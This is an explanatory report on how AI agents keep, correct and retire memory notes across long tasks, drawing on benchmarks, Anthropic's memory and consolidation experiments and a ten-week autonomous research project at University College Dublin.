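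Asawa and colleagues split the gain into stability and plasticity. Each of their sequences has several phases, such as the database before and after the migration. Gain on the first task of a new phase counts towards stability, because the agent can draw only on experience from earlier phases, and gain on the remaining tasks counts towards plasticity. They weight each part by its share of the tasks, so the two add up to the total gain.

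Sonnet with the notepad had the most stable learning but adapted less well to new information. Full context and Claude Code gained mostly by adapting within a phase. ACE, and GPT-5.4 with full context, showed almost no stability, so nearly all of their gain came from repeated practice on the same kind of task. These estimates are rough because each sequence changes phase only a few times.

In a research project, stability determines how much of an agent's learning carries over when conditions change, as they did when the Dublin agent moved from ten image classes to a hundred. An agent with high plasticity and low stability would improve steadily on the first problem but start the second with almost none of what it had learned.

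In the sales sequence, an agent gave too much weight to its most recent result. Each year it submits 75 forecasts and receives one overall score. After a score of 0.945, it decided that it had overestimated sales in New York, including those of one king-size bed frame, and forecast flat sales of about 228 a year for that bed. After the next score, 0.936, it decided that it had underestimated the same product and predicted growth of about 16 per cent a year, from 321 beds to 580. It could not have learned either thing from one score for 75 forecasts. A person with a log of both attempts would probably have chosen a forecast somewhere in between, or ignored a change of 0.009.

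The opposite failure was common on the database, where systems held on to early mistakes even after feedback that their answers were incorrect. In the medical sequence, another agent ignored relevant notes. It had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients, and the current study lacked the variables that defined 28 of them. Its notes from earlier studies covered some of those variables, but the agent decided that the groups belonged to "a different study schema" and gave all 28 the same three survival rates, which earned a reward of 0.005. Asawa and colleagues class this as a failure of plasticity, although it could equally count as a failure to reuse old knowledge. No system learned much in this sequence, even though the specialists had judged its structure learnable.

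### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3 tests learning within a single task, over minutes or hours. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 small games that the foundation's own studio designed. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, has at most seven kinds of action, and receives no instructions, so it must work out both the rules and the goal. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. Each level's score is the number of actions a capable human needed divided by the number the player used, squared. A player that takes ten times as many actions as the human therefore earns 1 per cent.

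In March 2026 the best model on ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.20 per cent. Their immediate successors, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, scored 0.18 and 0.43 per cent, according to figures relayed by the blogger ddxgz in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. Scores then rose very quickly, but they depend heavily on what the model can keep between moves.

ARC Prize now reports results for two set-ups. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The provider adapter uses the developer's features for managing context. For OpenAI's models, these features preserve hidden reasoning between moves and compact long histories.

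| Model | Standard harness (%) | Adapted set-up (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | 0.5 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 79 | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3 | 100 |

The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, and those for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reported the November scores in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

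The two columns for GPT-6 Astra describe the same frozen weights, and their scores differ largely because of memory. In the standard harness, raising the model's reasoning effort from low to maximum increased its score from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent. In the adapted set-up it scored at least 96.7 per cent at every setting, including the one with no extra reasoning. On games that it solved both ways, it also used 49 per cent fewer tokens in the adapted set-up. The model already kept good notes in the standard harness, using its own compact shorthand for objects, rules and unfinished plans, but having access to its earlier reasoning helped far more. An agent that starts a new session from a log is in a situation closer to the standard harness.

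With the adapter and at its maximum setting, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of levels. So a frozen model can now learn the rules of a small unfamiliar world faster than most people, at least when it keeps its own reasoning. Some of the rise may come from training on many similar games before release, which would leave the model less to discover. The foundation suspects this happened with its two earlier tests, and it made the private games for ARC-AGI-3 deliberately unlike the public ones.

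The games are also an easy setting for learning. ARC Prize points out that their rules are deterministic and their goals closed-ended, and every action gets an immediate response. A training run, by contrast, may take hours to produce a noisy result. Each game is a separate test, so a high score doesn't show whether a lesson from one game would help in the next.

### From one research task to the next

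Whether experience transfers between tasks depends partly on the tasks. *AgentCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compared sequences built so that earlier partial solutions, evidence or procedures could be reused later with ordinary sequences, which did not guarantee such reuse. The tasks covered coding, research questions and reasoning about language. The ordinary sequences hardly separated good memory designs from bad ones, while the controlled sequences showed clearer differences in how well each design took in new experience. On ordinary sequences and held-out tasks, memory often brought little gain and sometimes made agents worse. A laboratory that tries a memory system on a handful of loosely related projects could easily conclude that memory makes no difference.

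Qin, Deng and colleagues tested transfer between machine learning research problems, using some newer models, in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026). Their agents had 30 minutes for each problem in a stream of three to five related ones, such as predicting different targets from one shared dataset or forecasting electricity use at different stations. One copy of the agent kept its conversation and files throughout the stream, and another started each problem without them. Both could submit several solutions before choosing a final one, and neither saw the scores on the hidden test data.

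The researchers put all scores on a scale from 0 to 100. They measured the quality of the final solution and the speed of the search, defined as the best score so far, averaged over the 30 minutes. The table shows how much the agents with memory gained over those without.

| Agent | Gain in search speed | Gain in final solution |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
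| Claude Opus 5 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

All five agents found good solutions sooner with memory, but only Sonnet ended up with clearly better ones. On average, the agents with memory led by 24 points a quarter of the way through the time limit and by 1.2 at the end. Most of the advantage was a head start. Kimi K3, for example, reached its first working solution about nine minutes earlier when it had its old files and conversation. Once Qin and colleagues adjusted for the timing and quality of the first solution, memory gave no agent an advantage, so it did not make the agents better at improving a solution.

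Some of these differences are no larger than the variation between repeats. The researchers repeated the comparison three times, only for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its gain in search speed varied by up to 7.1 points, more than the 6.1-point gain itself. Its final results varied by up to 0.75 points, so the small losses for Sol and Opus 5 probably aren't real changes.

Opus 5 and Sol, the models that performed best without memory, also had the least to gain from it in their final results. In *ContinualSkillBench* (2026), however, stronger models seem to benefit more reliably, although the gains varied considerably by model and field. Agents in that benchmark write and revise reusable instruction files over 100 tasks in each of five fields. A better model may write better notes but need them less when the problem takes half an hour.

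Qin and colleagues also tested written lessons separately. Agents worked through a stream of forecasting problems, starting each session with only the cards they had written after earlier problems. Each card gave a claim, the evidence for it, and the conditions under which it might fail. Other agents received cards from an unrelated stream or no cards. Relevant cards improved the first solutions of Opus 5, Sol and GPT-5.4 by 2.6 to 5.9 points over unrelated ones, but then slowed their search. Sonnet showed the reverse. For Sonnet and GPT-5.4, unrelated cards improved the final result about as much as relevant ones did. In one case, very specific cards kept Sonnet using a weaker type of forecasting model than it might otherwise have found.

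## Choosing, correcting and retiring notes

The lesson cards that kept Sonnet using a weaker type of forecasting model may have been accurate about the problems it had solved, but they still hindered it on the next one. Every saved note carries this risk because it is a guess about what will matter later. An agent that saves a rule is guessing that the pattern will recur, and one that saves a checked fact is guessing that it will be useful in a later session without being checked again.

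A useless note wastes a little reading time, and a missing one can lead a later session to repeat the work. A false note can do far more harm, because later sessions build on it.

### One wrong note through five sessions

Suppose the agent in the hypothetical classifier project tests stronger cropping, which trains the network on smaller random pieces of each picture. Accuracy falls by one point. The job had started while the dataset was still copying, so the network trained on only 31,000 of the 50,000 images. The training program printed that number, but the agent looked only at the accuracy.

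1. In the first session, the agent writes "Stronger cropping hurts, −1.0 points. Don't repeat."
2. In the second, it plans ten trial runs and leaves cropping out, which looks like the log doing its job.
3. In the third, the network starts memorising its training images. Cropping is a standard remedy, but the agent rules it out. It tries dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and logs "Cropping doesn't work here, so used dropout."
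4. In the fourth, the agent shortens the log, which has grown long. The cropping entry becomes "This dataset doesn't tolerate altered images", with no experiment number.
5. In the fifth, the agent reads the general rule and the dropout entry. Since they agree, it counts them as two pieces of evidence, although both come from the same faulty run, and it spends the week redesigning the network.

Each decision was reasonable given the notes. The error is also hard to discover, because a session that trusts the note is less likely to do the one run that would expose it. Adding a few words to the first entry, such as "one run, not repeated, see output of experiment 12", would have given the third session a reason to look again.

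### What newer models choose to save

*The components of agent memory* (Anthropic, 6 November 2026) examines how Anthropic's models choose and maintain notes. One experiment used the database task from Continual Learning Bench. Each question started a new session, and only a folder of notes carried over. After answering, the agent learned the correct answer and could write a note for later questions. A careful agent could record a mistake, guess its cause, test the guess with a query and save the result as a rule. The models differed a lot in how far they got through these steps, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026).

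| Model | What it saved |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Scattered files of untested guesses about its mistakes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One reference document that separated checked facts from unchecked ones |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Answers marked as confirmed after grading, and corrections of wrong ones |
| Claude Opus 5 | Rules with the reason for trusting them, earlier answers, and warnings about traps |
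| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | Checked rules for answering later questions |

박 (2026) reports in *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* that, with memory, average reward rose from 0.564 to about 0.82 for Opus 5, from 0.655 to 0.838 for Opus 5.5 and from 0.644 to 0.833 for Sonnet 5.5. The maximum reward is 1, so Opus 5 gained about 60 per cent of the possible improvement and the two newer models each gained 53 per cent. The newer models started from a higher baseline and ended at about the same level, so these figures don't show that their notes were any better than Opus 5's.

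The task also makes note-taking easier, because it supplies the right answer after every question. The agent in the cropping example saw only a lower accuracy and never received a correct answer to compare its note with.

Anthropic also varied the instructions. Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 improved markedly when told only that they had a memory folder. The researchers then added specific rules one at a time, and a rule to record only failures removed most of the gain for both models. A plausible reason is that a failures-only folder leaves out confirmed rules and correct answers, which were much of what Opus 5 saved when left to choose. Failures still belong in a research log, alongside what worked.

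Sonnet 4.6 needed more direction. It read its notes before answering in less than half of cases, while Sonnet 5 did so in nine out of ten without a reminder. When the researchers told Sonnet 4.6 to read its notes first and then test its guesses explicitly, its score nearly doubled. A laboratory that wrote detailed memory rules for an older model should therefore test whether those rules make a newer one perform worse. Anthropic now gives its leading models only brief guidance, which is to write a note when someone asks for one or when something is clearly worth keeping.

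### Ten files against 413

The difference in selection was easier to see in *Pokémon Red*, a long role-playing game in which the player earns badges by beating eight gym leaders. Anthropic gave each model a folder for notes and compared the folders after about 10,000 steps. Sonnet 3.7, from early 2025, had one badge and 413 files in 225 folders, including a file for each battle, item and character it met. Fable 5 had four badges and ten files, with global.md at the top level and the other nine in two folders. (Some reports omit global.md and count nine.) InternetUA's *Аналіз минулого досвіду. Anthropic навчила Claude бачити сни та виправляти власні помилки* (2026) puts the text at about 978,000 characters for Sonnet 3.7 and 43,400 for Fable 5. At 3.5 characters per token, that is roughly 280,000 tokens against 12,000, so Fable 5 could read all its notes at the start of a session and still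 have nearly all of a million-token window free.

Most of Sonnet 3.7's records described a situation that kept changing, so they went out of date. The model spent more and more of its effort on the notes instead of the game. Around step 10,000, it started a fourth "main" memory folder, and over the next 17 steps it created six files, deleted nine and made no move in the game.

Fable 5 saved only information the game did not display, so it left out the player's money and position, which appear on the screen at every turn. It kept its current goal, plans for the gyms and rules for using memory in global.md, and used two folders, one for routes and one for what it had worked out about the game's mechanics. After failing to catch a Magikarp, one of the easiest Pokémon to catch, with seven balls in a row, it noted that changing the timing of the button presses had worked at once. Opus 5.5 also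 kept a small set of notes, revised them as it played, and finished the game.

The comparison can't show that the smaller folder caused the better result, because Fable 5 is a much stronger model and would probably have beaten Sonnet 3.7 even without notes. The 17 wasted steps are more direct evidence that a bloated memory did harm.

The principle also applies to research, with some adjustment. A useful test for a note is how much work a later session would need to recover the same information. An agent can list its queued jobs with one command, so a note about them is redundant and soon out of date. A reversed change leaves no trace in the code, so it is worth noting.

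### Checking notes against the raw record

However well an agent chooses, it writes its notes during the work, with only that session's view of what happened. Consolidation gives it another chance. Researchers at Letta, a company that builds agent memory, and at the University of California, Berkeley had earlier proposed that models use the idle time between requests to reorganise what they know. Anthropic calls its version dreaming, after the way a sleeping brain replays recent experience, and by May 2026 was teaching it to developers in a workshop, *Agents that remember*. Applied to the cropping example, it would work roughly as follows:

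1. Between working sessions, the harness starts a separate run and gives it the current notes and the raw transcripts of past sessions.
2. The model traces each note to the passage it came from. It finds that the cropping run used 31,000 images, while every other run used 50,000.
3. It rewrites the notes. The general rule against altered images goes, and the cropping entry becomes "not yet tested on the full dataset", with its experiment number restored.
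4. It looks for patterns across sessions, such as other jobs that started before a copy had finished, and adds a warning.
5. It moves the few notes that every session needs into the text that the harness loads at the start, and leaves the details in other files with links to them.

Few notes should reach the last step, because a wrong note at that level enters every session and, according to Claude Code's documentation, agents follow long instruction files less closely.

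Anthropic's *Pokémon* experiment included a case much like the cropping example. The player has to cross Mt. Moon, a cave system, from west to east. A one-way drop near the western entrance leads back to the earlier route. Claude used a nearby building, the Pokémon Centre, as its landmark, but had wrongly noted that the building stood east of the mountain. On leaving the building, Claude concluded that it had already crossed the mountain and added a note that Mt. Moon was done. A few steps later it went over the drop. The navigation tool did not show the drop, so Claude decided that it had only walked too far west and still believed it was east of the mountain.

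Claude fell three times, and after the third it said it would stop to avoid going in circles. The test software automatically prompted it to continue, so it retreated to an earlier city to heal its Pokémon, but it never reached Cerulean City, the next destination. The researchers then ran consolidation on the folder with the wrong note. Claude compared the notes with the transcript, found the mistake and rewrote the entry. With the corrected notes, it walked straight back to Mt. Moon and reached Cerulean City.

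This is a single case, and the researchers chose a folder they knew contained an error. The repair was possible only because the transcript contained the right answer. The cropping example has the same weakness, since the review succeeds only if the training program printed the number of images. If it had printed nothing, the transcript would have matched the note, and only a new run could have revealed the mistake. Consolidation can correct what an agent misread or misremembered, but not an experiment that was itself misleading.

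### What a reorganised memory is worth

Consolidation can also build new material from old records. Anthropic tested this on the internal documents of Stainless, a software company it had bought in May, using about 350,000 files and 420 million tokens. Over 128 sessions, agents running Opus 5 explored the files and wrote a wiki. Each session continued the previous one's work, adding pages, merging duplicates and checking claims against the documents. The researchers then scored answers to 25 questions by the share of grading criteria each answer met.

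| What the agent could use | Criteria met |
|---|---|
| Wiki after 2 sessions | 13% |
| Wiki after 128 sessions | 48% |
| Search alone | 53% |
| Search and wiki | up to 61% |

Even after 128 sessions, the wiki alone did worse than searching unprepared documents. Using both beat search alone by 8 points, a modest gain on only 25 questions, and took about 20,000 fewer tokens per question.

Whether the wiki saves more tokens than it took to build depends on how often people use it. If each of the 128 sessions processed 500,000 tokens, which is a guess, building it took 64 million tokens, and at that rate it would take 3,200 questions to save as many. For a research project, tokens are the wrong measure, because one lesson might prevent a six-day training run.

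The benefit of a wiki also depended on the kind of question. On 24 questions about company acquisitions, more than half of which drew on several files, an agent with a wiki scored 87 per cent and one with search alone scored 73 per cent. In a legal task where most answers could each be found in a single file, the wiki didn't clearly help. In another, the agent turned ten documents totalling 115 kilobytes into a wiki of 68 pages and 203 kilobytes, so a reader would have done better with the originals. In research, wikis are most promising for questions that span many experiments.

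### Notes that used to be true

Unlike the Mt. Moon note, which was false from the beginning, some notes are true when the agent writes them and become false when the world changes. Designers have paid less attention to this problem. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a survey of 435 papers on always-on agents, which found that researchers work more on accumulating and retrieving information than on governing or discarding it.

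*TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when old entries stay. In its main test, a simulated agent repeatedly chose a tool for a task and learned whether the choice had worked. Partway through the 160 tasks, the correct tool changed without notice. A second test repeated this with real data files, and in a third, a user's preferences changed. The table gives the success rate after a full reversal, averaged over 50 runs.

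| Memory | Tools, simulated | Tools, real files | User preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.309 | 0.298 | 0.837 |
| Append-only (keep every entry) | 0.210 | 0.203 | 0.138 |
| Replace an entry after a new success | 0.210 | 0.203 | – |
| Clear the memory after a failure | 0.796 | 0.771 | – |
| TEPA | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.872 |

Append-only memory did worse than no memory because the agent kept retrieving a tool that no longer worked. Replacing old entries with new ones didn't help either, because that system wrote an entry only after a success. As long as the old tool kept failing, nothing replaced its entry.

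TEPA gives each entry a key for what it is about and a value for what it claims. It also counts the observations that supported the entry (s) and those that contradicted it (f), and estimates how likely the entry is to hold:

q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

TEPA labels each entry as a hypothesis, active or revoked, and the agent retrieves only active entries. A new claim normally needs three supporting observations before it can become active. TEPA revokes an entry if q falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. This rule alone would be slow, since an entry with 20 successes would need 49 contradictions. TEPA therefore also revokes an entry when its recent success rate drops below 0.34, once there are at least three outcomes. If "recent" means the last three, two contradictions are enough. Revoked entries move to an archive, where people can inspect them and TEPA can restore them if the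 old conditions return.

Switching off only revocation reduced TEPA's score from 0.950 to 0.211, so nearly all of the effect comes from retiring old entries. Most of the remaining errors came from the first few attempts after the change, before enough contradictions had built up.

The results are weak evidence of how a language model would treat an outdated note, because in all three tests a fixed program chose the actions and followed whatever the memory returned. A good model might notice that a note is old or that the tool has just failed. Zhou and colleagues used a language model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, in a separate test of updated facts. TEPA scored 0.890 and append-only memory 0.583, but keeping only the latest value for each fact also scored 0.890. When questions required combining several facts, TEPA's score fell to 0.040. On user preferences, its overall success was statistically indistinguishable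 from having no memory.

The most useful result for a research log is that memory does harm when the loss from following outdated entries exceeds the benefit of the entries that are still correct. If the agent retrieves an outdated entry with probability ξ and then follows it with probability η, the loss is ξη. An agent that retrieves the outdated entry half the time and follows it in 60 per cent of those cases gets 30 per cent of its attempts wrong for this reason alone.

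Research findings are also harder to label than tools. The Dublin agent found that mixup hurt with ten image classes and helped with a hundred. If the key were just "mixup", the new result would retire the old one, which was still true for ten classes. Including the number of classes in the key would preserve both results, but someone would have to know in advance that it matters. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes such keys are available. A dated entry that states its conditions is a cruder safeguard, but an agent can write one without knowing which condition will matter.

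### Several agents writing to one store

Laboratories often run agents in parallel. A shared memory lets one agent's discovery save work for the others, but it also allows their edits to conflict. In another of Anthropic's legal tasks, several agents building a wiki wrote contract terms into one table and overwrote each other's entries. A brief based on that wiki covered only 41 of 57 required facts.

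This can happen even when every agent behaves sensibly. Suppose two agents open the same table of results. One adds experiment 41 and saves the file. The other, still working from the older copy, adds experiment 42 and saves, which erases the entry for experiment 41. Neither agent gets an error message, and a later session may run experiment 41 again.

Software can prevent this by refusing to save a file that has changed since the agent opened it. ZenML's *Context Engineering and Memory Management for Production Agent Systems* reports that Anthropic's memory system includes such controls, as well as permissions. A2X's workshop material says the system also keeps every earlier version of a file and lets developers give a session read-only access. Read-only access seems sensible for agents that do routine work, since one agent's mistake could otherwise mislead all the others.

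The researchers changed how agents divided the work on the legal wiki by having Claude study the failures, propose new instructions and rebuild the wiki. Claude worked out that the contract terms mattered most. Under the new instructions, each contract got its own page, written by a single agent that quoted the terms word for word, and coverage rose. A research group could similarly keep one file per experiment, written only by the agent that ran it.

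Separate files prevent overwriting, but they don't ensure that anyone combines the lessons. *memory and dreaming for self learning agents*, a talk by Anthropic staff, describes agents that repeated the same mistakes because each saw only its own share of the work, while the shared notes went stale. The speakers' remedy was to consolidate lessons from all the transcripts. However, a mistake in the combined notes reaches every agent at once.

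### Saving little or keeping everything

Fable 5's ten files support saving little, and so does the experience of Theahura's company, which found no benefit in giving agents their old transcripts. GrepMem supports keeping everything, since exact values that summaries had lost could be recovered from its unedited log.

Saving little is right when the agent can easily look up the current state, or when the same few rules apply repeatedly, as in *Pokémon* and the database task. It is also right for text the harness loads automatically, because that text takes up space and attention in every session. Keeping everything is right when nobody can predict which questions will come up, as with the odd warning that later pointed to a faulty GPU.

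The positions conflict less than they seem to, because one is mainly about what the agent reads by default and the other about what it can find when it looks. Sonnet 3.7 had trouble because it treated hundreds of files as working notes and kept trying to maintain them. An unedited log needs no maintenance. For a project of a hundred experiments, the ten million tokens of transcript estimated earlier would take up about 35 megabytes, which is negligible next to the training data. Deleting the transcripts would also leave nothing to check the notes against during consolidation.

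## A ten-week research programme run from one log

The agent at University College Dublin logged its failed experiments as well as its successes. In their August 2026 study, Safdar and Saadeldin list the title, result and fate of nearly every experiment, so readers can trace how the log affected the project. The project took about ten weeks, 150 training jobs and 2,400 GPU-hours.

### The problem and the loop

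A vision transformer normally cuts a picture into patches and treats each patch as a token, so its attention compares places in the picture. The Dublin agent had to find out whether a network that used channels as tokens could compete with standard networks of similar size. Each channel maps how strongly one feature, such as a certain kind of edge, appears at every point of the picture. Attention in this network could therefore compare only features, and convolutions, which combine neighbouring pixels, handled position. Safdar and Saadeldin chose the problem partly because language models' training data contains much more about attention between places, so some of the agent's default choices were likely to be wrong.

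The agent worked from a command line and followed the usual logging cycle, with strict extra rules. Experiments ran one at a time and each changed one thing, so any change in accuracy had a single explanation. After submitting a job, the agent had to end its turn, and a script woke it when the job finished. The agent kept a change only if the new network beat the best one so far, called the champion. Queueing and training took about nine-tenths of the ten weeks.

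Every log entry had the same seven fields:

1. an identifier and a title naming the one thing changed
2. the motivation, in two or three sentences
3. the paper or code behind the idea, or a statement that the agent had extrapolated it
4. the exact change to the code or settings
5. the budget, meaning the number of weights, the amount of computation and the expected time
6. the result, the difference from the champion and a sentence of interpretation
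7. whether the agent had kept or discarded the change

### What people did

Safdar and Saadeldin recorded every human intervention.

| When | What people did |
|---|---|
| Start | Set the question, the limits on the design, the budget and the workflow |
| During the first CIFAR-10 phase | Told the agent to end its turn after submitting a job |
| Before the second CIFAR-10 phase | Gave access to papers and code repositories, allowed changes to the code itself, and required a source for each idea |
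| Move to CIFAR-100 | Allowed a larger network and told the agent to re-tune its training settings |
| During CIFAR-100 | Pointed out a plateau and asked for structural changes |
| During CIFAR-100 | Required a full reading of the log at the start of each session and introduced a short summary of it |
| Before ImageNet | Required bold structural ideas and a check of each idea's novelty, and suggested five directions |
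| Start of ImageNet | Changed the benchmark and the testing procedure |
| End | Stopped the project |

People also watched the agent for one or two hours a day during active phases, or 50 to 100 hours in total if every weekday was active. The agent chose each experiment, wrote the code and interpreted the results, but people supplied much of the direction, and the ImageNet experiments included versions of all five suggestions.

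### Where the accuracy came from

CIFAR-10 has 60,000 pictures, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as cats and ships. CIFAR-100 has the same number of pictures in 100 classes, so each class has only 500 training pictures. ImageNet-1K has about 1.3 million larger photographs in a thousand classes. The score on all three is the percentage of test pictures for which the network ranks the correct class first.

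| Stage | Changes kept | Champion's accuracy, start → end (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, experiments 1–6 | 4 of 6 | 69.67 → 92.52 |
| CIFAR-10, experiments 7–13 | 5 of 7 | 92.52 → 94.11 |
| CIFAR-10, experiments 14–42 | 6 of 29 | 94.11 → 95.10 |
| CIFAR-10, with papers and code changes | 8 of 21 | 95.10 → 96.59 |
| CIFAR-100, larger network | 10 of 31 | 81.34 → 83.37 |
| ImageNet-1K | 2 of 18 | 77.65 → 77.91 |

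The first experiment gained 21.41 points, 79.5 per cent of the total improvement on CIFAR-10. It added feedforward layers, which the model lacked. These small networks process each token after the attention step, and almost every transformer has them. The log was still empty, so memory did not contribute to the project's largest gain.

The 29 experiments from number 14 onwards gained 0.99 points in total, of which 0.68 came from switching off mixup. The agent kept proposing plausible changes to the settings, and nearly all of them failed. After people gave it access to papers and let it change the code, the share of experiments that altered code rose from 5 to 76 per cent, and the share of changes the agent kept rose from 21 to 38 per cent. The average gain from a kept change rose only from 0.17 to 0.19 points.

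On ImageNet, the two changes that were kept added 0.14 and 0.12 points. The network grew from 22.2 million weights at the start of that phase to 26.6 million in its final version, so its extra size may explain part of the gain.

The log probably contains some lucky results that the agent treated as findings. Of the 35 kept changes in the published record, 13 added 0.10 points or less. Three on CIFAR-100 added 0.01 points each, which is one more correct picture in 10,000. Training the same network again from different random weights can easily shift the score by more than that, and the researchers did not repeat every accepted run.

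### What the log carried

The log did preserve results along with reasons. The agent tried multi-head attention in experiments 3 and 58, and accuracy fell both times. It explained that splitting each channel's map among several heads leaves each head with less information for comparing channels, and it kept a single head.

At one point the researchers dropped the seven-field template to save tokens, and they report that the agent's decisions became measurably worse, though they give no figures. This is the closest the study comes to an experiment on memory. The template may have helped by giving later sessions better notes to read. Having to write down a motivation and a source may also have improved the choice of experiment, even if the entry was never read again.

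The log did not stop the agent from repeating itself. Experiment 19 deepened the first stage of the network and lost 0.56 points, and experiment 36 used the same depths and lost 0.31. Experiments 18 and 38 also appear to have tested the same change, which failed both times. The agent had altered its training settings in between, so it may have retested on purpose. Safdar and Saadeldin count retrying ideas in new circumstances among its strengths. However, in their list of interventions they date the rule about reading the whole log to the CIFAR-100 phase, well after these repeats.

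That rule soon led to context degradation, because the log grew longer than the agent could attend to. To address this, the agent wrote a compact document of "empirical laws", which it regenerated from time to time and read once per session alongside the full log. The researchers found later proposals more coherent, but did not measure this. The agent kept fewer of its changes when it later worked on ImageNet, though ImageNet is also a harder benchmark.

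Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested which kind of short record works best in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*. Their agents entered machine learning competitions and wrote fast GPU programs, making 50 or 100 scored attempts at each problem with a context of only 32,000 tokens. One version of the agent saw only its latest attempts in full, another had a rolling summary of the older ones, and a third had a short digest of every attempt and could open the full record of any of them.

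The digests did best with all three models on both kinds of problem. On average, they beat the version that kept only recent attempts by 8.6 per cent, while the rolling summary beat it by 0.3 per cent. With digests, the agent saw some record of 42 earlier attempts on average, compared with about six for the version that kept recent ones in full, and it used a third fewer tokens. For the strongest model on the competitions, the digests' advantage was only 1.6 per cent.

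Tam and colleagues also tried turning successful lessons into standing rules that the agent saw at every step. This helped less than deleting lessons the agent had stopped using, partly because rules stayed in force after the solution had changed and they no longer applied. The Dublin agent's "empirical laws" could become outdated in the same way, but it still read the full log and could at least check them against it.

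*Deep Researcher Agent* (2026) describes a much tighter limit, for an agent whose memory never exceeds about 5,000 characters, however long it runs. A brief written by people can take up 3,000, which leaves around 2,000 for the agent's log, or 20 characters for each of a hundred experiments. The agent therefore keeps its best results and recent decisions and drops routine entries. In the Dublin project, about two-thirds of the entries recorded discarded changes, and this agent would have dropped most of them.

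### Memory, rule or judgement

Safdar and Saadeldin rated how much the workflow and the model contributed to each of the agent's habits. They based the ratings on their own reading of the run and did not test them.

| Habit | Due to the workflow | Due to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Always building on the current champion | Mainly | Slightly |
| Following only one design at a time | Mainly | No |
| Changing settings when structural changes were also allowed | Partly | Partly |
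| Playing safe after a bold idea failed | No | Mainly |
| Returning to familiar, well-cited papers | No | Mainly |

Memory is not one of their categories, so it is worth asking, for each failure, whether the agent lacked information that a better log would have provided.

The settings that stopped working at larger scale come closest to a failure of memory. On CIFAR-10 the agent had switched off mixup and also label smoothing, which trains a network to be slightly less than certain of each answer. Switching label smoothing back on for CIFAR-100 gained 0.30 points. Together the two settings account for 1.07 of the 2.03 points gained in the whole phase, so more than half of the progress on CIFAR-100 came from undoing decisions made on CIFAR-10.

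The log contained enough for the agent to suspect these settings, since the identifiers showed the phase and the budget field showed the size of the network. But it had no field for the conditions under which a finding held. One CIFAR-100 entry, for example, records 84.11 per cent, higher than any CIFAR-100 network the agent kept in its ordinary runs, yet the agent discarded the change. Longer training would explain this, but the published table does not give the length of the run.

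The model's judgement was also at fault, because a researcher who moved from ten classes to a hundred would normally recheck the training settings. The study is inconsistent on this point. Its breakdown lists exploring the settings again after a change of scale as the model's own work, but according to the text, the model did so only after people told it to. Safdar and Saadeldin recommend labelling each finding with its conditions and automatically retesting the most important ones whenever those conditions change.

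The long plateau on CIFAR-10 looks more like a result of the agent's rule of keeping only changes that improve on the champion. This is a form of hill-climbing, so the agent can't go through a worse design to reach a better one, and it can't combine two changes that fail separately but would work together.

Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared such rules in *FML-bench* by giving six agents the same language model, the same code editor and 100 steps on each of 18 machine learning problems. An agent that kept only improvements scored 0.192 overall, almost the same as the best of the agents that explored several branches, which scored 0.193. It ranked first on problems where small changes often helped, but sixth where improvements were rare.

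Zou and colleagues then built an agent that started with the same simple rule and branched from several earlier candidates once progress stalled. It scored 0.208. The lead is small, and they divided the problems into the two groups after seeing the results. Still, the pattern fits Dublin well. Nine of the agent's first 13 changes there helped, but only six of the next 29 did, so the project probably needed a different rule from about experiment 14.

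The rule can't be the whole explanation, though, because it stayed the same when the plateau ended. The agent could now read papers and alter the code, and its instructions now encouraged new mechanisms. Since these changes happened at once, nobody can say which mattered most.

On ImageNet, the agent failed to act on its own advice. Its champion there used low-rank attention, which compares each channel with a small set of summaries instead of with every other channel. The next five experiments were small variations on this design, and all failed. During this stretch the agent wrote log entries such as "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", then proposed another variation. The sixth experiment tried something different, but it crashed at first and lost 0.52 points after a repair.

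A better memory would hardly have helped, because the agent remembered that it should change direction. The rule allowed this but required a new design to beat a carefully tuned champion at the first attempt. An agent with better judgement would have accepted that risk earlier, and a better rule would have given the new design several experiments to mature. Judgement seems the likelier cause of another failure. Without prompting, the agent never proposed several directions listed in the brief, including training the network to imitate a larger one, even though it had read the brief.

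### Other long projects

The Dublin study describes one run of one agent on one problem. It did not compare the agent with a human researcher working on the same problem with the same resources, which Safdar and Saadeldin consider the comparison most likely to strengthen or overturn their conclusions. They also never ran the project without the log.

*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a slightly longer project at Amazon, in which agents ran more than 220 experiments over twelve weeks on two book recommendation systems. An experiment took 9 to 19 hours on one system and 6 to 52 minutes on the other. On the slower system, agents passed their findings from job to job for about ten weeks.

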